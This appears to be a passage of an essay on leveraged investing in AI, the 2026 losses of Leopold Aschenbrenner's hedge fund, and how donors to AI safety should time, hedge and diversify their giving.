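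Brown analyzes a concentrated AI portfolio with an edge of 40% a year and volatility of 50%, figures he considers extremely optimistic. The best leverage is 0.4 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6, which gives growth of 32% a year, or 17% in six months. At leverage of 3.2, growth is zero. At 4, it is −40% a year, so in a typical year the investor loses about a third of her money despite her 40% edge.

But nobody knows their edge. The table shows what $100 typically becomes after a year, relative to cash, if volatility is 50% and the true edge is 40%, 20% or 10%.

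| Leverage | Edge of 40% | Edge of 20% | Edge of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $127 | $108 | $100 |
| 1.6 | $138 | $100 | $85 |
| 2 | $135 | $90 | $74 |
| 3.2 | $100 | $53 | $38 |
| 4 | $67 | $30 | $20 |

Someone who expects a 40% edge and chooses leverage of 1.6 earns nothing extra if the true edge is 20%. Leverage of 0.8 still gives her three-quarters of the growth rate she would get at 1.6 if she is right, and it is the best choice if the edge is only 20%. At 0.8 she borrows nothing and keeps a fifth of her money in cash.

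The right amount to put into long-shot options is at least as sensitive to the investor's estimates. Suppose the S&P 500 will either reach 14,000 by December 2029, so that the $170 call pays about 24 times its price, or finish below 10,000, so that it pays nothing. Someone who gives the first outcome a 10% chance should put 6% of her wealth into the option. At 5%, which few people could reliably tell from 10% when estimating the chance of an AI boom, she should put in less than 1%, and at 4% nothing.

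The formula also overstates how much leverage to take, because it assumes that prices move smoothly and that the investor can adjust her position as they fall. In practice, a sudden 25% fall wipes out anyone with leverage of 4.

### The rise of Situational Awareness

The largest test of these ideas is Situational Awareness, the hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave Chow and colleagues comments on "AGI and the EMH". OpenAI fired him in April 2024. That June he published a 165-page essay, also called *Situational Awareness*, which argued from trends in computing power and data that AGI was coming much sooner than most people thought, and he launched the fund. Its first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to Goldman (2025), *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher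 turned a viral AI prophecy…*. They and others put in roughly $225 million, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*.

Aschenbrenner reasoned that better AI would need enormous numbers of chips, data centers and power stations, and that investors had not noticed. His fund bought shares in companies that supply them and shorted companies it expected AI to hurt, later including software firms such as Salesforce and Adobe. He said on a podcast at the time, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." He had almost all his own wealth in the fund.

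Aschenbrenner's fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and was managing more than $1.5 billion by October. On 24 July 2026, he told investors that it had gained 439% in the first half of that year and invited them to add money.

AI shares were already falling. Shares in memory-chip makers such as SK Hynix and SanDisk fell about 30%, while the software shares Aschenbrenner had bet against rose by a similar amount, so his fund lost on both bets. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, describes what followed, drawing largely on *The Wall Street Journal*. Banks asked for more collateral, and the fund sold shares to provide it. The sales pushed prices down further, and rival traders who had worked out what the fund owned bet that it would have to sell more. Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of his stake in Anthropic, but the deal fell through.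 On 30 July the hedge fund Citadel bought most of his public shares at more than 10% below the market price, and he used the money to pay off his lenders.

The fund lost 67% in July. "We came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us", he told investors in a letter seen by the Reuters reporters Sen and Saini.

Reports differ on how much the fund had borrowed. Roytburg describes both leverage of three to four times and three to four borrowed dollars for each dollar of capital, but leverage of three to four times means only two to three borrowed dollars. Stanciuc gives roughly four to one, and the German article *Auf Pump (2026)* gives about three to one. The lower figure fits the losses better. A 30% fall would wipe out 90% of the fund's capital at leverage of three and more than all of it at leverage of four, though the fund's private holdings and its sales as prices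 fell would have reduced the loss.

The fund's size is also uncertain. According to The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses*, several outlets put its peak at $45 billion and its remaining assets at $10 billion, while CNBC at first reported about $24 billion. If the fund lost 67% in July and had $10 billion left, it started the month with about $30 billion, unless investors added or withdrew large sums during the month.

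Aschenbrenner kept the Anthropic stake, worth about $5 billion. As Brown explains, no bank will lend against private shares that have no daily price and that the owner can't freely sell, so no bank could seize them. He was also lucky, since he had tried to sell most of the stake that week.

### After the sale to Citadel

Within about a week the fund made a new $400 million investment. In September it began buying options on AI and technology companies including AMD and CoreWeave, according to International Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner Returns to the Market After Situational Awareness' Rout* (2026). It lost 65% in the third quarter but was up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, which cited the *Journal*.

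AI shares slumped again in October, although the S&P 500 lost only 0.87%, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. At the end of September, Situational Awareness owned more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian data-center company whose shares then fell 58%. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, which draws on CNBC, notes that the fund may have sold before the fall. If it kept the shares, it lost about $255 million, or some 2.5% of a $10 billion fund, so a position of that size can fall sharply without endangering the whole fund.

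On 24 November Aschenbrenner sent investors a letter of more than 160 pages predicting "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. He expects most of today's companies to lose their value along the way. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that his fund has nevertheless stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and started looking for a chief risk officer. Aschenbrenner summed up the new policy as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". The fund may borrow again one day, but less than before.

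### Was it the thesis, the leverage or luck?

The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* notes that companies are building the infrastructure Aschenbrenner predicted, and that some of his shares recovered right after the forced sale. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review of his essay's forecasts, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. But being right about data centers doesn't prove that the shares of the companies behind them were too cheap. Investors sold in July because they doubted that all the spending would earn a return, and it's still unclear whether it will.

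Brown thinks the 439% gain was better evidence of excessive borrowing than of foresight. Under his optimistic assumptions and with the best leverage, a half-year gain that large would come less than once in a century. With leverage of 4, the same assumptions give it a chance of about 9% in any half-year, but they also give a chance of about 3% in any month, or roughly 30% over a year, of losing two-thirds of the money.

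The fund also showed some skill by buying when AI shares fell in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. It correctly judged that other investors had overreacted. But the roughly $459 million of Intel options it held early that year did well partly because the US government decided to invest in Intel, a decision that had little to do with a forecast of AGI.

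Cliff Asness, who runs AQR, told The Free Press, "You never go full Kelly." That is sound advice, and the fund probably went far beyond full Kelly, which is leverage of 1.6 on Brown's figures. Leverage of 3 would be full Kelly only with an edge of 75% a year, and leverage of 4 only with an edge of 100%. The bet was too big even if Aschenbrenner was right about everything else.

The earliest investors still did very well. The fund was reportedly up about 1,000% in its first two years, including 270% in the first five months of 2026. Combined with its 88.5% gain for 2026 through September, this implies that someone who invested at the start had between five and six times their money by then, while someone who joined at the end of May had lost about half. Many investors must have come late. Even if the fund's $1.5 billion in October 2025 had doubled by the new year, the next six months' gains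 would have taken it only to about $16 billion, well below any estimate of its peak size.

Many South Korean households that had borrowed to buy shares in Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix also faced margin calls in the same week as Aschenbrenner. Margin loans in South Korea had reached a record 38 trillion won ($26.4 billion) in June 2026. The country's main share index more than doubled in the year to 22 June, but had lost roughly a third of its value by the time Brown wrote. Borrowing tends to rise with share prices, so a record after such a boom isn't surprising in itself. But brokers in Seoul and banks on Wall Street had both kept lending against the same few companies, so when prices fell, each forced sale reduced the value of other borrowers' collateral.

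## Charitable money and the ethics of owning AI companies

A forced sale can ruin a household's retirement, but people can take more risk with money they plan to give away, because the second $10,000 given to a large charity does about as much good as the first. Suppose a donor with $10,000 can make a bet with a 55% chance of doubling her stake and a 45% chance of losing it. If she wants the money for herself, she should bet 10% of it under the Kelly criterion. If she plans to give it all to a cause with a budget of $100 million, she should bet everything, since her expected donation rises to $11,000 and losing the money would hardly affect the cause.

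That reasoning fails if the cause's other donors make the same bet, because the cause would then have a 45% chance of losing its whole budget. AI safety (work to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe) has this problem because many of its future donors hold their wealth in AI companies.

### Giving now or later

A donor who waits can invest the money, but each dollar may do less good later. Chow and colleagues call the case for giving early "impatient philanthropy." People with short timelines discount the future more than the market does, so they should give sooner, or even borrow to give if they can borrow cheaply.

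The name is a play on patient philanthropy, an idea associated with the economist Philip Trammell. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…* points out that $1,000 growing at 5% a year becomes $17 million in 200 years. Trammell also argues that impatient donors will fund today's needs anyway, so a patient donor can add more by saving until the impatient donors' money has run out.

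Suppose donations do no good once transformative AI arrives, and investments earn 5% a year until then. If the yearly chance of arrival is 3%, waiting a year makes a donation worth about 2% more (1.05 × 0.97). If the chance is 13%, or roughly even odds within five years, waiting makes it worth 9% less. But a donor who expects AI shares to return 20% a year should wait even at 13%, because the donation would be worth about 4% more (1.20 × 0.87). The decision therefore depends on expected returns as well as timelines.

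*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* argues that donors who expect AGI soon should favor charities that help quickly over those whose benefits take many years.

### Spending schedules for AI safety

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls the whole AI safety budget, about $4 billion, and spends it on research and on influence over AI developers. In the model, returns diminish steeply, so doubling a year's research spending speeds up research by only 23%. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%. The chance that AI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts add little, later ones add a lot, and the last ones add little again.

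The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The dates are the median years for AGI. The post gives slightly different figures in different places for two of the hard cases.

| Difficulty of AI safety | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2040 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

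Funders were actually spending at most 3%. If safety is hard and there is plenty of time, a funder does better to let the money grow until there is enough to reach the point where each extra dollar helps most. If AGI is likely by 2030, there isn't time for the money to grow that much.

The best spending schedule does 39% better than spending 4% a year if AGI is due around 2030 and safety is of medium difficulty, but less than 2% better if AGI is due around 2050 and safety is hard. In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) calculated that a funder who wrongly expects medium timelines gains 40% by switching to the schedule for short ones. A funder who makes the opposite mistake gains 20% by correcting it, so spending too slowly is the worse mistake in this model.

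The exact percentages are not very reliable. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook had thought about some of them for only five minutes. It largely leaves out safety research that other people pay for. Its budget is based on an estimate that donors in effective altruism, the movement behind the EA Forum, had $32.3 billion. Of that, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after the post appeared. The model assumes that money grows smoothly, and does not allow for a donor losing everything or for new donors with far more money.

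### Saving for the intelligence explosion

The current argument centers on new donors. In Forethought's July 2026 conversation *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson think philanthropists should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. They expect investments to return 10 to 100 times their value and AI workers to remove the hiring problems that now stop charities from growing quickly.

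In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, estimates 30–50%, mainly because other future donors are also invested in AI. A donor who gives $1 billion now might supply half of this year's funding. If she waits until it grows to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other donors are preparing to give will also have grown tenfold, and her share will be about 1%.

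Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025) makes the same point with smaller numbers. In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and someone with $200,000 is deciding whether to give it all now or half each year. The second $100,000 would raise the charity's funding by 9% if given this year (from $1.1 million to $1.2 million), but by only 1% if given next year. According to the EA Forum Podcast (2026), Kaufman was donating 80% of his income by May 2026, a larger share of a smaller income than when he worked at a big technology company.

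MacAskill's best reply is that good projects are scarce, with perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of opportunities worth funding each year now. Carol N answers that organizations need years to learn and build trust, so giving now creates opportunities to give later. Some preparation is also inherently slow, such as testing how crops grow in nuclear winter conditions. Carol N's other example, the $20 billion going into the 2026 US elections, is less convincing, because high election spending doesn't show that more would help.

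Waiting also gives a donor better information about what works. But some of that information will exist only if someone makes grants first, and MacAskill himself worries that charities may need real-world experience that AI labor can't speed up.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom a commenter quoted under Carol N's post, thinks the money will come too late, because by then people will be dead, will have lost control, or will be succeeding with plenty of funding. Carol N replied that MacAskill expects the futures in which humanity survives to vary enormously in value, so money could still matter a great deal. But a donor who plans to hand billions to AI workers during the transition has to trust those systems when doing so is most dangerous. Forethought says the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

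Many large donors haven't delayed by choice. In August 2026, much of the money that people at AI companies had promised to give away was still in shares they couldn't easily sell. All of Anthropic's co-founders, including Amodei, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so his 10% promise understates his commitment. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, warn that donors from AI companies are entering a broken philanthropic system.

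### Mission hedging

A donor who waits to give has to choose what to own. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2017) proposed mission hedging, which means holding assets that pay the most when a charity's money would do the most good. A foundation that fights lung cancer might buy tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares should rise, and the foundation will have more money when there are more smokers to help.

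In Roth Tran's model, moving a dollar from one asset to another changes the expected good by:

E[U′] × E[difference in returns] + Cov(U′, difference in returns)

Here U′ is the good that one more dollar does, E is the average over possible futures, and Cov is covariance, which is positive when two things tend to be high together. The first term increases with average returns, and the second is larger when returns tend to be high in the futures where money is most useful.

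Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar does one unit of good if progress is slow.

| | AI shares | Share index |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $1 after fast progress | $2.40 | $1.50 |
| Value of $1 after slow progress | $0.60 | $1.50 |
| Expected good if a dollar does twice as much after fast progress | 2.7 | 2.25 |
| Expected good if a dollar does half as much after fast progress | 0.9 | 1.125 |

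The 2.7 is the average of $2.40 × 2 and $0.60 × 1. Both investments return $1.50 on average, so the whole difference comes from the covariance term. If a dollar does twice as much good after fast progress, AI shares would match the index even if they returned only $1.25 on average.

It's unclear which case applies to AI safety. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn. When fast progress leaves few draws, each one matters more because someone else is less likely to find the same idea later. But fast progress also leaves investments less time to grow. When the essay included that effect, no reasonable inputs made hedging better than ordinary investing.

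AI shares may also be a poor hedge. Across US industries from 1973 to 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns averaged 0.21, or 0.04 after removing market-wide movements. Semiconductor shares tracked scores on AI tests only slightly better than the S&P 500 did (0.17 against 0.15). In the essay's model, a diversified portfolio with some leverage usually did more good, and its author was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not mission hedge.

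Those data mostly predate the AI boom, and the link is probably stronger now. But AI shares slumped in July and October 2026 while AI was improving quickly, so their value still depends heavily on what investors will pay. A separate argument for buying them, that the market underestimates AI, doesn't depend on having a charitable mission.

Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that mission hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". Most foundations don't use it, partly because owning companies they campaign against could upset their donors.

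### Does buying shares help AI companies?

Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone might refuse to own AI companies. Whether their investment would fund those companies in practice depends on who receives the money. A buyer of existing Nvidia shares pays the previous owner, not Nvidia. A buyer of new shares, or an investor in a private AI company's funding round, gives the company money for chips and staff.

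Buying existing shares could still help a company indirectly, because higher share prices lower its cost of capital, the return investors demand for funding it. Commenters on the EA Forum's *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in* disagree about whether a small purchase has this effect. Skeptics say professional investors will sell when a share rises above the price they have in mind, which cancels out the purchase's effect.

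*The Impact of Impact Investing*, by Berk and van Binsbergen, estimates how much investors who avoid companies on environmental or social grounds raise those companies' cost of capital. Their combined effect is less than 0.01 percentage points, or 0.08 with a generous estimate of how many such investors there are, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*. For a company raising $1 billion, that is at most $800,000 a year, and one donor accounts for a tiny fraction of it.

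Those estimates are for companies in general, and young AI companies depend more on outside money. *AI stocks could crash* argues that a crash could modestly delay transformative AI, because startups would struggle to raise money. Share prices can therefore affect AI development, even though no ordinary investor can move them.

In a LessWrong exchange on *ashl's shortform*, one commenter assumed a much larger effect and still defended buying. The commenter thought that if someone invested $5 billion in Nvidia and half of it went into building AI infrastructure, donating an extra return of 1% to AI safety would make up for the harm. That means $50 million of donations would offset $2.5 billion of infrastructure, and the commenter gave too little support for this 1-to-50 ratio. The commenter also cited Nvidia's roughly 500% lead over the S&P 500 in five years, but a donor deciding today can't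 count on a similar lead.

Complicity is harder to quantify. One participant in *Ethical AI investments?* compared the complicity objection to the idea that anyone who touches a problem gets blamed for it, and noted that buying a computer helps Nvidia more directly than holding its shares. The participant is right about the effects, but a person can reasonably refuse to profit from something they consider gravely wrong, even if refusing changes nothing.

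### Conflicts of interest

Owners of AI shares gain when AI companies grow faster, which may make them slower to support regulation or a pause. EA Forum critics raised this worry when Aschenbrenner started his fund in 2024. They also feared that its investors cared more about technological progress than about safety. In his favor, he had given up OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the fund's profits could have become a new source of money for AI safety. The critics thought his influence on governments would matter more than his investments.

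After the fund's losses in July 2026, some people on the Forum compared him with Bankman-Fried, whose charitable fund he had once worked for, and called for more deference to experienced people. Others replied that he had started a private fund with investors outside effective altruism, so the movement could learn little from its failure. FTX is the more useful precedent for charities. People quit their jobs to start AI safety organizations because FTX money was available, and that money vanished within months.

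Anthropic's planned stock market listing raises the same issues on a larger scale. Anyone who thinks Anthropic is making AI more dangerous has a good reason not to buy new shares in the listing, since that money goes to Anthropic. Buying shares from an employee gives Anthropic no money and may fund a donation to AI safety. But organizations that depend on such donations may find it harder to criticize Anthropic.

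### Should donors with AI wealth diversify?

For most of them, the mission hedging example suggests yes. Suppose AI safety's other donors own only AI shares, so they have four times as much to give after fast progress as after slow progress ($2.40 against $0.60). Suppose also that a dollar's value is proportional to the problem's urgency divided by total funding. Then even if fast progress makes the problem twice as urgent, each dollar does half as much good as it would after slow progress. In this case the index does more good than AI shares, by 1.125 to 0.9.

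AI shares would then have to return about $1.88 on average, a quarter more than the index, to be an equally good choice. Someone who expects MacAskill's tenfold returns will think they easily exceed that. A donor without a strong view on prices should sell some, which would also reduce her financial interest in faster AI. If she is in the US and the tax on selling deters her, she can usually give shares that have risen in value directly to a charity, which can sell them tax-free.
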